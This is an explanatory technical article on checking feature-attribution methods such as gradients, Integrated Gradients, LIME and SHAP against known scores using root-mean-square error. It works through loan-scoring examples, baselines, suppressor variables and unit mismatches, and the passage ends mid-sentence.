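# Checking feature attributions against known scores with root-mean-square error, and what the error misses

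## Attributions, known scores and root-mean-square error

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each input of a predictive model, showing how much each input contributed to one particular output. People use attributions because many models are too large to understand by reading them. If a neural network or a few hundred decision trees compute a number from a loan applicant's details, neither the applicant nor the lender can tell from the model itself which details affected the result. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to compute the scores, and these methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

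When attributions disagree that much, we need known scores to check them against. Known scores, or "ground truth", are scores we have good reason to take as correct, and where they exist, we can judge an attribution by its distance from them. Root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference, is a simple measure of that distance. Known scores are hard to get, though. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point to the lack of both ground truth and an agreed definition of "attribution". A model small enough to work through by hand avoids both problems for now.

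### One prediction of a loan model

Suppose a lender scores applicants with the formula

$$\text{score} = 20 + 0.5 \times \text{income} - 1 \times \text{debt} + 2 \times \text{years in job},$$

with income and debt in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 60, a debt of 30 and two years in the job scores 24. The average applicant scores 35. An attribution accounts for the missing 11 points.

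| Feature | Coefficient | This applicant | Average applicant | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.5 | 60 | 50 | +5 |
| Debt | −1 | 30 | 20 | −10 |
| Years in job | +2 | 2 | 5 | −6 |

The last column is the attribution. It lists each feature's contribution, which is the amount the feature adds to the output at this input. Here, a contribution equals the feature's coefficient times the applicant's difference from the average. The contributions sum to −11, which equals the gap between the two scores. Sarpong and Commey call this property completeness.

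A feature's contribution is easy to confuse with its coefficient, but the two can have opposite signs. In the row for years in the job, the coefficient is positive because longer service always raises the score, while the contribution is negative because this applicant has served less time than most.

The average applicant is the baseline here, meaning the reference input (or distribution of inputs) against which an attribution measures contributions. With a baseline of zero income, zero debt and zero years, the same lender's formula would give contributions of +30, −30 and +4, which would suggest that the job hardly mattered. *midr* (2025), a paper on decomposing model predictions, uses "baseline" for the starting output (35 in the table) rather than the input that produces it.

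### Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP

With a formula this short, nobody needs a method. For larger models, a handful of methods recur.

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input being explained. For the loan formula, it returns the coefficients. Computing it for a neural network takes only one backward pass, but the slope at one point can miss most of a feature's effect. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.993, but the slope at 1 is only about 0.034.

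Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, repairs this by averaging the slope along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ and multiplying by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores then sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the exponential example the single feature receives the full 0.993.

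*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents LIME, which is designed for models that one can only query and so needs no access to slopes. LIME switches off parts of the input at random, collects the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the copies nearest the original. This linear model is called a surrogate because it is a readable stand-in for the real model near this input. Its coefficients are the scores. In the paper's example of a flu prediction, sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

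The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Start at the baseline and switch the features to the applicant's values one at a time, noting how far the output moves when feature $i$ takes its turn. The Shapley value of $i$ is the average of that movement over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\Big[v\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big],$$

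where $d$ is the number of features, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$, and $v(S)$ is the output with only the features in $S$ switched on. Three features have six orders, which is an afternoon's arithmetic at worst. The number of subsets to evaluate doubles with every added feature, though, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20.

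Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this idea. Their KernelSHAP procedure finds Shapley values by a weighted linear regression on the model's outputs for different subsets of features. Run over every subset, the regression returns the exact values; run over a sample, as in practice it must be for larger models, it returns estimates. For a linear model with independent features they also give a shortcut, $w_i(x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$, which is how the last column of the loan table came about. (The shortcut as printed takes the model's intercept as the starting output. That would be 20 here, and 20 − 11 is not 24. The sum works only from the average score of 35.)

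The loan formula is an easy case for all these methods because no feature's effect depends on the others. Suppose the lender adds 12 points for applicants who have both a guarantor and collateral, and nothing for those with only one. This is an interaction, an effect of two or more features together that is not the sum of their separate effects. If the baseline applicant has neither, the Shapley calculation gives each feature 6 points, because the feature added second is credited with all 12 and each comes second in half the orders. If the baseline applicant already has a guarantor, collateral is credited with all 12 points and the guarantor with none. Sarpong and Commey work through the same case using just the product of two features, and they count both answers as valid relative to their baselines.

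The even split also hides whether the two features act together. A different lender, who awarded 6 points for a guarantor and 6 for collateral, would generate the same two scores. Yet losing the guarantor would lower an applicant's total by 6 points with that lender and by 12 with the original one. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note the general problem in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, which is that an attribution gives each feature its own number even when only a group of features acting together produced the output.

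### Root-mean-square error

Write $a$ for the list of estimated scores and $g$ for the list of known ones. Over $d$ features,

$$\mathrm{RMSE}(a,g) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i - g_i)^2} = \frac{\lVert a-g\rVert_2}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The right-hand form is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two lists, divided by the square root of their length.

Suppose the known loan contributions are $g = (5, -10, -6)$ and a method that can only query the lender's formula returns $a = (6, -8, -4)$. The differences are 1, 2 and 2. Their squares are 1, 4 and 4, with a mean of 3, so the RMSE is $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73 points. Dividing the Euclidean distance, 3, by the square root of the number of scores, $\sqrt{3}$, gives the same result. The RMSE is in the same units as the scores, so a reader can compare it with the 11 points to be explained, provided that both lists use the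 same scale and sign convention.

Mean absolute error, the usual alternative, averages the sizes of the differences without squaring them, which gives 5/3, or about 1.67. Suppose a rival method returns $(5, -10, -1)$, which is exactly right for income and debt but misses the third score by 5. Its mean absolute error is also 1.67, but its RMSE is 2.89. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones with the same total, and RMSE equals mean absolute error only when every miss has the same size. The heavier penalty seems right here, since an applicant who relied on the rival's list would think that two years in the job had barely counted against them.

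Root-mean-square error can compare any two lists of paired numbers, and researchers who study explanations use it on quite different pairs. Prediction error compares a model's outputs with what happened in the world, such as whether borrowers repaid, so it measures how well the model predicts. The lender's formula could predict repayment badly and every number in the contribution column would still be right.

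Surrogate error compares the outputs of a stand-in model, such as the one LIME fits, with those of the model it stands in for. This figure is the most likely to cause confusion, because it is also an RMSE, also concerns explanations, and is often called fidelity. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) uses RMSE in this sense. It replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a piecewise linear one, draws 50,000 artificial points around the case to be explained, and computes the RMSE between the surrogate's predicted probabilities and the original model's. Across five datasets, the piecewise linear surrogate's error is on average 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, a LIME variant that samples differently.

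Those results show a good fit, but they do not establish that the scores are right. A linear surrogate that copied the lender's formula perfectly would have a surrogate error of zero, but its coefficients (0.5, −1 and 2), if reported as contributions, would have an RMSE of 7.42 points. This mistake could happen in practice, because Shrestha and colleagues take their feature scores from the surrogate's fitted coefficients. Subhash and colleagues explain that the two kinds of error need separate treatment because a surrogate makes predictions that can be compared with the model's, while a list of attributions does not predict anything by itself.

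Attribution error measures how far estimated attribution scores are from known ones. In a typical case, *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) sets up 100 ground-truth models with up to five inputs each, fits linear and tree-based models to imitate them, and compares the attributions from the fitted models with those from the originals, using mean absolute error. The estimates were closer when the original model was linear, and varied widely when it was not. Some of that error presumably comes from the fitted model rather than the attribution method, because a model that has learned the wrong function will yield the wrong scores however carefully they are computed.

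### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the way a model behaves or computes. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give that judge. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also treats plausibility as independent of whether the explanation is faithful and whether the model was correct.

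An attribution that helps users isn't necessarily correct either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at their task by trusting the model only when the highlights looked sensible, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

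Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human labels, because an explanation has to cover a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and people's labels reflect what the model *ought* to have done. If the known scores came from a panel of loan officers who wrote down how much each feature should matter, a low RMSE would show that the attribution agrees with the loan officers, but the lender's formula might weight the features differently.

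They also object to treating faithfulness as a matter of yes or no. Every explanation simplifies, so somebody can always find an input on which it fails, and they ask instead for measures of degree. RMSE is such a measure, which is part of its attraction. But it directly measures only the distance from a list of scores, and the guarantor example shows that a low error doesn't guarantee faithfulness, even when the list comes from the model itself. An attribution of 6 and 6 matches the exact Shapley values, so its error is zero. It correctly reports an average over the orders in which features can be added, but a borrower who read it as the effect of losing the guarantor would be wrong by half.

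No accepted test settles such cases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes validating faithfulness as an open problem because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and so rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. Distance from known scores is another proxy, and the question is when a small distance shows that an explanation is faithful.

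## Choosing the known scores

In the loan example, the known scores came straight from the formula the lender wrote down. Most models that people want explained don't come with such a formula, so the known scores have to come from elsewhere. People can mark the features they think should matter. A researcher can generate artificial data and take the scores from the generating rule, or alter a real dataset so that any successful model must use a planted feature. The researcher can also get the scores from a model, either by reading them from a simple model's formula or by changing a trained network's inputs and recording how the output changes.

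*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) divides these sources mainly into data ground truth and model ground truth. Data ground truth comes from the process that generated the data or labels and identifies the features that determine the right answer. Model ground truth comes from the model and identifies the features that influence its prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. If the model has learned something other than the intended rule, an attribution that matches one ground truth will not match the other.

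### Human annotation and generated data

Human annotations are at best data ground truth because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue, they reflect what the model ought to have done. Zhou and colleagues point to SmoothGrad, which refines the plain gradient to produce cleaner pictures. Its developers counted this as an improvement, although it is unclear whether the correct picture should be clean. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) warn in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that an expert may reject a correct explanation because the model exploits a real statistical pattern that no expert has noticed yet.

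With artificial data, the researcher at least knows the rule. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, placed T-shaped and L-shaped blocks on noisy images of 64 × 64 pixels, trained three kinds of model to classify the images, and counted only the pixels of the shapes as important. They then compared sixteen attribution methods, and popular ones often did no better than random scores or edge-detection filters, neither of which uses the model.

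That result counts against the attribution methods if the models used the shapes and nothing else. The generating rule cannot guarantee that they did, because it describes the images and their labels, whereas the attribution methods described the trained models.

### The blame problem

When an attribution doesn't match scores from the generating rule, the method may have described the model badly, or the model may have learned something other than the rule. We can't tell which from the mismatch alone. Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*.

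Suppose the lender's formula supplies the training labels for a new model, and that in the lender's records each extra thousand of debt goes with exactly 0.3 fewer years in the job. A model that doesn't use years in the job and gives debt a coefficient of −1.6 instead of −1 can then make the same predictions as the formula for every applicant on record. For our applicant, with a debt of 30 and two years in the job, this model's contributions are (5, −16, 0), while the formula's are (5, −10, −6). An attribution method that reported the new model's contributions exactly would have an RMSE of 4.90 points against the formula's.

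It is hard to call even the model wrong here, since its predictions are right. The records contain the same information twice, and the labels don't determine which copy a model will use.

Redundancy of this kind affects benchmarks for graph neural networks, which make predictions about graphs (sets of connected points). One benchmark plants house-shaped groups of points in a graph and treats the whole house as the correct explanation. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that a square or a triangle also leads to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, so a network may never need the whole house. The paper proposes searching for the most compact pattern that works for the particular trained network and using that as the known explanation.

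*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) adds that a trained network may predict poorly and use an entirely different rationale, and that some benchmarks are so easy that picking points or connections at random finds the answer. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* states the concern in its title and reports experiments on three datasets called infection, community and saturation.

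Clark and colleagues concede that, for their own images, a model that uses only some of a shape's pixels is equally correct. One of their measures therefore records only the share of the total attribution that falls on the shape. With RMSE, however, each unused pixel counts as an error if every pixel of the shape has a positive known score.

Akhavan Rahnama also describes a case where the known scores directly conflict with the model. The OpenXAI benchmark generates clusters of points and sets which features matter in each one. When Akhavan Rahnama plotted a trained network's decision boundary over these data, one cluster's known scores gave no importance to the horizontal feature, although the nearest part of the boundary separated the classes by that feature.

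### Suppressor variables

A model can also depart from data ground truth while being the best possible model for the task. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a minimal example. The target $z$ is either −1 or 1. One feature measures it with an added disturbance $n$, and the other measures only the disturbance:

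$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad y = z.$$

If the disturbance is independent of the target, $x_2$ predicts nothing on its own. But the model $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ recovers the target exactly, because $(z + n) - n = z$. A feature like $x_2$ is called a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model may need to adjust the reading for the patient's age.

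The model's coefficients are (1, −1). Wilming and colleagues count a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the target, which rules out $x_2$. Their definition doesn't fix a number for $x_1$, but giving it a score of 1 yields known scores of (1, 0). An attribution that reports the model's coefficients exactly then has an error of

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-1)^2 + (-1-0)^2}{2}} \approx 0.707.$$

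The list (1, 0) has some basis in a method called Pattern, which scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. Here the output is $z$, and if both its values are equally likely, its covariance is 1 with $x_1$ and 0 with $x_2$. Measured against this list, an attribution of (1, 0) would have no error, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what happens when $x_2$ changes. For example, when $z = 1$ and $n = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. Setting $x_2$ to 0 without changing $x_1$ raises the output to 4.

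Haufe and colleagues defend the data side by considering how people use attributions. A regulator who sees a high score for sex in a hiring model will suspect discrimination, but the model may be using that attribute to remove its influence from other features. A doctor looking for something to treat could waste effort on a suppressor, because changing it doesn't affect the disease. Haufe and colleagues therefore propose, as a necessary condition for these uses, that a non-zero score should indicate an association with the target.

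The gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all violate the condition. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found the same failure in simulations with other methods, including permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures the drop in accuracy. It also acknowledges that the effect of suppressors in real applications is hard to estimate.

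Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If the disturbance rises by 1 in the world, both measurements rise by 1 and the output doesn't change. The jump from 1 to 4 came from editing one entry of the model's input while holding the other fixed. The two results are compatible because the two sides are describing different interventions.

They disagree about removal tests for the same reason. Removing $x_2$ makes the model's predictions worse, so a high score for $x_2$ would pass a test that removes features and measures accuracy. Haufe and colleagues count this against the test, while someone who wants to know how the model works would consider the result correct.

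Akhavan Rahnama holds that explanation techniques must explain the model and not the data. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues also want explanations to describe a model faithfully when it relies on undesirable correlations. A bank auditing its model for such correlations needs known scores that include them.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between two ways of computing Shapley values depends on the application. The interventional version breaks the dependence between the known features and the missing ones. The observational version fills in the missing features based on the known ones, so a feature that the model ignores can receive credit through its correlation with a feature that the model uses. In their example, the observational version gave body mass index credit for the predictions of a mortality model that did not include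 it.

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on two tasks. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features with each version, then replaced as many as ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. In the second, they used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a sparse linear model. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

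The observational version still doesn't meet Haufe and colleagues' condition. In the suppressor example, suppose the disturbance is so large that $x_1$ alone gives almost no information about $z$. Knowing either feature alone then barely changes the expected output, but knowing both changes it to $z$. The Shapley calculation therefore splits the credit almost evenly, giving about half to the suppressor.

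For measuring faithfulness, the case for taking the known scores from the model is stronger, because a correct description of the model should not have an error of 0.707. Data ground truth is relevant to a question that many users care about, and Haufe and colleagues accept that several notions of correctness can coexist. But a researcher who reports distance from data ground truth as a measure of faithfulness is measuring something else.

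### Planting a feature that the model must use

One way to avoid the dispute is to build a dataset in which the model can use only the intended feature, but this is harder than it looks. Zhou and colleagues re-examined a dataset of dogs and birds in which the background matched the label perfectly. Its creators had taken the background to be the correct explanation, but a model trained on the dataset could reach high accuracy from the background alone, the animal alone, or both.

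Their own procedure, from 2021, first weakens the link between the original content and the labels. In a two-class dataset, each label keeps its value with probability $r$ and flips otherwise. A model that relies only on the original content then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% when $r = 0.5$. Next, they alter the inputs according to the new labels, for example by adding a watermark to every positive image. A model whose expected accuracy exceeds the limit must be using the watermark. On 200 test images with $r = 0.5$, the chance of reaching 95% accuracy by luck, without using the watermark, is below one in $10^{40}$.

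A missing watermark can be informative too. If positive images carry one along the top edge and negative images carry one along the bottom, a model can classify both by checking only the top edge. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where an alteration could have appeared as part of the correct region.

For their main experiment, they trained 100 ResNet-34 image classifiers on pairs of similar bird species, with labels assigned at random ($r = 0.5$). Each dataset had one planted artefact: blur, a change in brightness or hue, pixel noise, or a watermark. About 70% of the classifiers exceeded 95% accuracy, and for these almost all the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for random scores.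 The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

The classifiers relied more heavily on the artefacts as training progressed, so the share of attribution inside the region should have risen. It clearly rose only for SHAP with watermarks. That was also the only case where making the artefacts more visible had a consistent effect, which is unfortunate because people most need help with artefacts they cannot easily see.

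When $r$ is above 0.5, the original image regains some predictive value, so the altered region's correct share falls below 100%. Zhou and colleagues therefore computed Shapley values for accuracy, with the altered region and the rest of the image as the two players. For a perfect classifier, the altered region should receive at least $1.5 - r$, or 70% at $r = 0.8$. SHAP's scores for watermarks fell as $r$ rose, as expected, but many of the other results were outside the permitted range.

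They ran similar tests on beer reviews. After assigning labels at random, they changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The resulting model exceeded 97% accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles. Attention weights set how heavily the network draws on each word, and some researchers read them as attributions. Yet only 8.6% of this model's total attention weight fell on articles, which made up 7.9% of the words.

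Rationale models, which select some of the words and classify from those alone, did much better. With one exception, they selected the articles almost perfectly. But when Zhou and colleagues made articles informative in only half of each review, the models also selected uninformative articles from the other half.

The procedure supplies only some of the known scores needed to compute an RMSE. With random labels and a near-perfect model, scores outside the altered region should be about zero, but the procedure doesn't determine how to divide the credit among the watermark's pixels. An RMSE over individual pixels would have to assume a division, such as equal shares, and would then penalise a correct attribution for a model that recognised the watermark from a single letter. The procedure also requires training a new model on altered data, so Zhou and colleagues recommend using it to test attribution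 methods before applying them to the model of interest.

### Reading a model or intervening on it

Akhavan Rahnama finds that a model with a readable formula is the only source of known scores that avoids the blame problem. In a logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features, and each term $w_i x_i$ can serve as a known score. For the loan formula, these terms are the contributions from a baseline of zero. Nobody can object that the model failed to learn these scores, because they come from its own formula. However, each class of model needs its own derivation, and a method that explains a logistic regression well may still fail on the large networks that people want explained.

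Intervening on a trained network offers known scores for models that nobody can read. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define the known score of a component $S_j$, such as a part of an image, as the drop in the model's output when they remove it:

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j).$$

A version of the blame problem can return here, because a network may behave erratically on an input with a piece missing. The framework builds on FunnyBirds, an earlier dataset of artificial birds. FunnyBirds includes birds with missing parts in its training images so that the network is familiar with such inputs.

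Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the approach to three types of data. For images, they reduce the birds to silhouettes in 47 classes and remove parts such as the beak or tail. For time series, they trace the outline of each silhouette and record its distance from a fixed centre, which produces sequences of up to 1,251 steps. Removing a wing from the bird then changes the corresponding stretch of the sequence. For tabular data, they use three features that take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and they label each row by whether

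$$0.5\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right) + 0.25\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right) + 0.125\sin\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right) > 0.6.$$

Here they don't remove a feature altogether but lower it by a single step.

The trained models have F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1, of 0.98 for the tabular data, 0.89 for the silhouettes and 0.63 for the time series. The comparison still works with a poor model, because the known scores describe whatever the model has learned.

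The nine methods include the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and KernelSHAP. RISE averages the model's output over many random masks, DeepLIFT passes the difference from a reference input back through the network, and LORE fits decision rules to artificial cases near the one being explained. The other two are versions of T-SHAP, a Shapley method for stretches of a time series. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues mainly use similarity, which adds up the overlap between two distributions of importance and equals 1 when they are identical. They don't report RMSE. The table gives each method's mean similarity to the known scores, with a dash where they did not test it.

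| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| T-SHAP, regions of interest | – | 0.386 | – |
| T-SHAP, sliding window | – | 0.424 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

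Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that no method is consistently faithful across the three types of data. The silhouette results don't support much of a ranking, because the standard deviations for the three leading methods are about 0.43. A second measure, of how well the scores separate relevant from irrelevant pixels, reverses the order. LIME gets 0.93 and KernelSHAP 0.85, while the others are close to the 0.5 that random scores would get.

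Some of the settings may also have hurt particular methods. KernelSHAP had only 25 samples per image, and on the time series it treated every step as a separate feature. In the known scores for the silhouettes, every pixel of a part has the same value, so a method that found the wing but concentrated its scores along the wing's edge would get a lower similarity.

The gradient's near-perfect result on the tabular data has a simpler explanation than superior faithfulness. For a step of 0.01,

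$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } x_j \text{ lowered by } 0.01) \approx 0.01 \times \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}.$$

The known scores are therefore very nearly slopes, multiplied by a common factor that cancels when each list is scaled to the same total. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, KernelSHAP and LIME all used a reference value of zero, so they estimate the effect of a much larger change than the known scores do.

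For example, if the model's output is the weighted sum of sines and the case is (1, 0.5, 0.5), the features contribute 0.5, 0.177 and 0.088 measured from zero, so the first accounts for 65% of the total. But the sine curve is flat at its peak, so lowering the first feature by one step reduces the output by only 0.00006, compared with 0.0028 for the second and 0.0014 for the third. The framework's known scores would give the first feature about 1% of the total. A method that reported the contributions from zero exactly would have a similarity of 0.36. The four methods that use a zero reference may also have made real mistakes on the tabular data, but the published figures don't distinguish those mistakes from the difference in what the scores measure.

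Removing whole components, as in the silhouettes and time series, avoids this mismatch but can give known scores of zero to inputs that matter. For example, a model that returns the larger of its two inputs, $\max(x_1, x_2)$, outputs 1 at the point (1, 1). If removal sets an input to 0, removing either input leaves the other at 1, so the output doesn't change and the known scores are (0, 0). Lowering each input separately by a single step gives the same scores. An attribution of (0, 0) then has an RMSE of zero, and the Shapley answer of (0.5, 0.5) has an RMSE of 0.5, even though removing both inputs takes the output from 1 to 0. Zhou and colleagues use a model that computes a logical OR to raise the same objection to tests that remove features one after another.

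When features have an effect only in combination, removing them one at a time errs in the opposite direction. In the earlier guarantor and collateral example, removing either one eliminates the whole bonus, so the known scores are (12, 12).

Both errors show up in the totals. In the first example, the known scores add up to 0 although removing everything changes the output by 1, and in the second they add up to 24 although the change is 12. Exact Shapley values add up to the correct total. A researcher who prefers simple removals can at least compare the totals and remove some pairs of features together before computing an RMSE. Testing pairs is useful even when the totals agree, because two interactions with opposite effects can cancel in the sum.

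## Putting both sets of scores in the same units

An attribution can describe a model correctly and still have a large error, if the known scores measure something else. In the tabular data of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, for instance, the known scores described one small step while most of the methods measured from zero. A linear model with three features is enough to produce the problem. Take

$$f(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3$$

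at the input (2, 1, 4), in a dataset whose feature means are (1, 1, 2). The output is 8, compared with 3 for the average input.

| What the scores measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution, from a baseline of zero | 6 | −2 | 4 | 8 |
| Shapley value, from the average input | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every row is exact, yet the distance between the Shapley values and the contributions is

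$$\sqrt{\frac{(3-6)^2 + (0+2)^2 + (2-4)^2}{3}} \approx 2.380.$$

The average input has contributions of (3, −2, 2) when measured from zero. Adding these to the Shapley values gives (6, −2, 4) and reduces the error from 2.380 to 0, so the original error came entirely from the different baselines and not from a mistake about the model.

Mismatched units can also reverse a ranking of methods. If the Shapley values are the known scores, a method that reports slopes has an RMSE of 1.291 and looks better than one that correctly reports the contributions from zero.

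In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) argue that attribution methods disagree more because they measure effects differently than because they differ in quality. If so, much of the disagreement should disappear once the scores are in the same units.

### Output scale and baseline

A classifier's output can be a probability $p$ or the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Known scores taken from the formula of a logistic regression are in log-odds. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) takes its known scores from logistic regression and naive Bayes, so it runs the attribution methods on log-odds instead of class probabilities.

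Suppose the output of 8 above is a log-odds. The probability is then 0.9997, compared with 0.953 for the average input. Shapley values computed on the probability are about (0.026, 0, 0.021), which gives a root-mean-square error of 2.06 against (3, 0, 2). Rescaling can't fix this, because the first score is 1.5 times the third in log-odds but only 1.2 times the third in probability. Probabilities flatten out near 1, so a feature adds less when it comes second than when it comes first, and this creates an interaction that the log-odds don't have. The method has to be run again on the same output that the known scores describe.

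Both sets of scores also need the same baseline. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices as zero, the population mean, samples from the training data, and references suited to the type of input, such as a blurred image. *XAI-Units* (2025), a benchmark that derives known scores from hand-built models, uses zero unless otherwise stated. A method that measures from the average input would have an error on such a benchmark even if it worked perfectly.

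Koenen and Wright show the effect of the baseline in a simulation with a known rule,

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + X_3^2 + X_4 + \text{noise},$$

where $X_2$ has a mean of 2. They trained a neural network on 2,000 cases and explained 1,000 more. The gradient was close to 1 for all three linear terms, whatever the feature's value. Multiplying the gradient by the feature value gave the expected contributions from zero, which for $X_2$ should average 2. Integrated Gradients gave similar scores from a baseline of zero, but with the feature means as the baseline, the scores for $X_2$ shifted downwards. A feature with a large score under one baseline can have a score of zero under another, as $x_2$ does in the table above.

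In an additive model, changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's scores by the same amount. This doesn't change the correlation between two methods' scores for that feature across many cases, but it might change how features rank within a case. This fits what Koenen and Wright found on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Methods other than plain gradients correlated highly on each feature but often disagreed about which features mattered most for an individual.

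For a curved effect, "the average" can mean the effect at the average input or the average of the effect over the data. In the simulation, $X_3$ is spread evenly between −1 and 2, so its mean is 0.5. The square of that mean is 0.25, but the mean of $X_3^2$ is 1. Integrated Gradients from the average input would therefore score this feature at $x_3^2 - 0.25$, while SHAP with the whole dataset as background would score it at $x_3^2 - 1$. A researcher who corrects for the wrong average leaves an error of 0.75 in every score for this feature.

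### Coefficients and contributions

For tabular data, LIME standardises each feature before fitting its linear surrogate, by subtracting the mean $\mu_i$ and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Its coefficients $\theta_i$ therefore give the change in output per standard deviation. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, convert them back with

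$$\theta_i' = \frac{\theta_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad \theta_0' = \theta_0 - \sum_i \frac{\mu_i\theta_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\theta_0$ is the intercept. They also switch off LIME's option of sorting continuous features into bins, since a coefficient for a bin would need a different conversion.

If the three features in the linear example have standard deviations of 0.5, 2 and 1, a perfect LIME fit has coefficients of (1.5, −4, 1) and an intercept of 3. The raw coefficients make $x_2$ look most important, and their RMSE against the contributions from zero is 3.33. Dividing the coefficients by the standard deviations recovers the slopes, (3, −2, 1), and an intercept of 0. Multiplying the slopes by the feature values then gives (6, −2, 4) and an error of 0.

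Some evaluations leave out the multiplication. Carmichael and Scheirer criticise two 2020 studies for checking LIME and SHAP against the coefficients of a linear regression. Akhavan Rahnama makes a similar objection to the OpenXAI benchmark, which uses the weights of a logistic regression as known scores, so every case has the same "local" answer.

The opposite mistake is to multiply twice. Akhavan Rahnama writes the completeness property as $f(x) = \sum_j \phi_j x_j$ and applies it to both LIME and SHAP. If $x_j$ is the raw feature value, this works for coefficients but not for SHAP values, which are already contributions. Multiplying (3, 0, 2) by (2, 1, 4) would total 14 for an output of 8. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, the multiplier is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent.

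Multiplying a feature's slope by its value gives its contribution only when the effect is linear. The slope of $x^2$ at $x = 2$ is 4, so the product is 8, but the feature contributes 4. The tangent line there is $4x - 4$, and the attribution leaves out the intercept of −4. LIME can therefore fit a curved model very well near the input and still have a large error against the model's known contributions.

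SHAP's scores need a different correction, because they measure each feature from its average effect. If $C_i$ is feature $i$'s known contribution, the comparable score is

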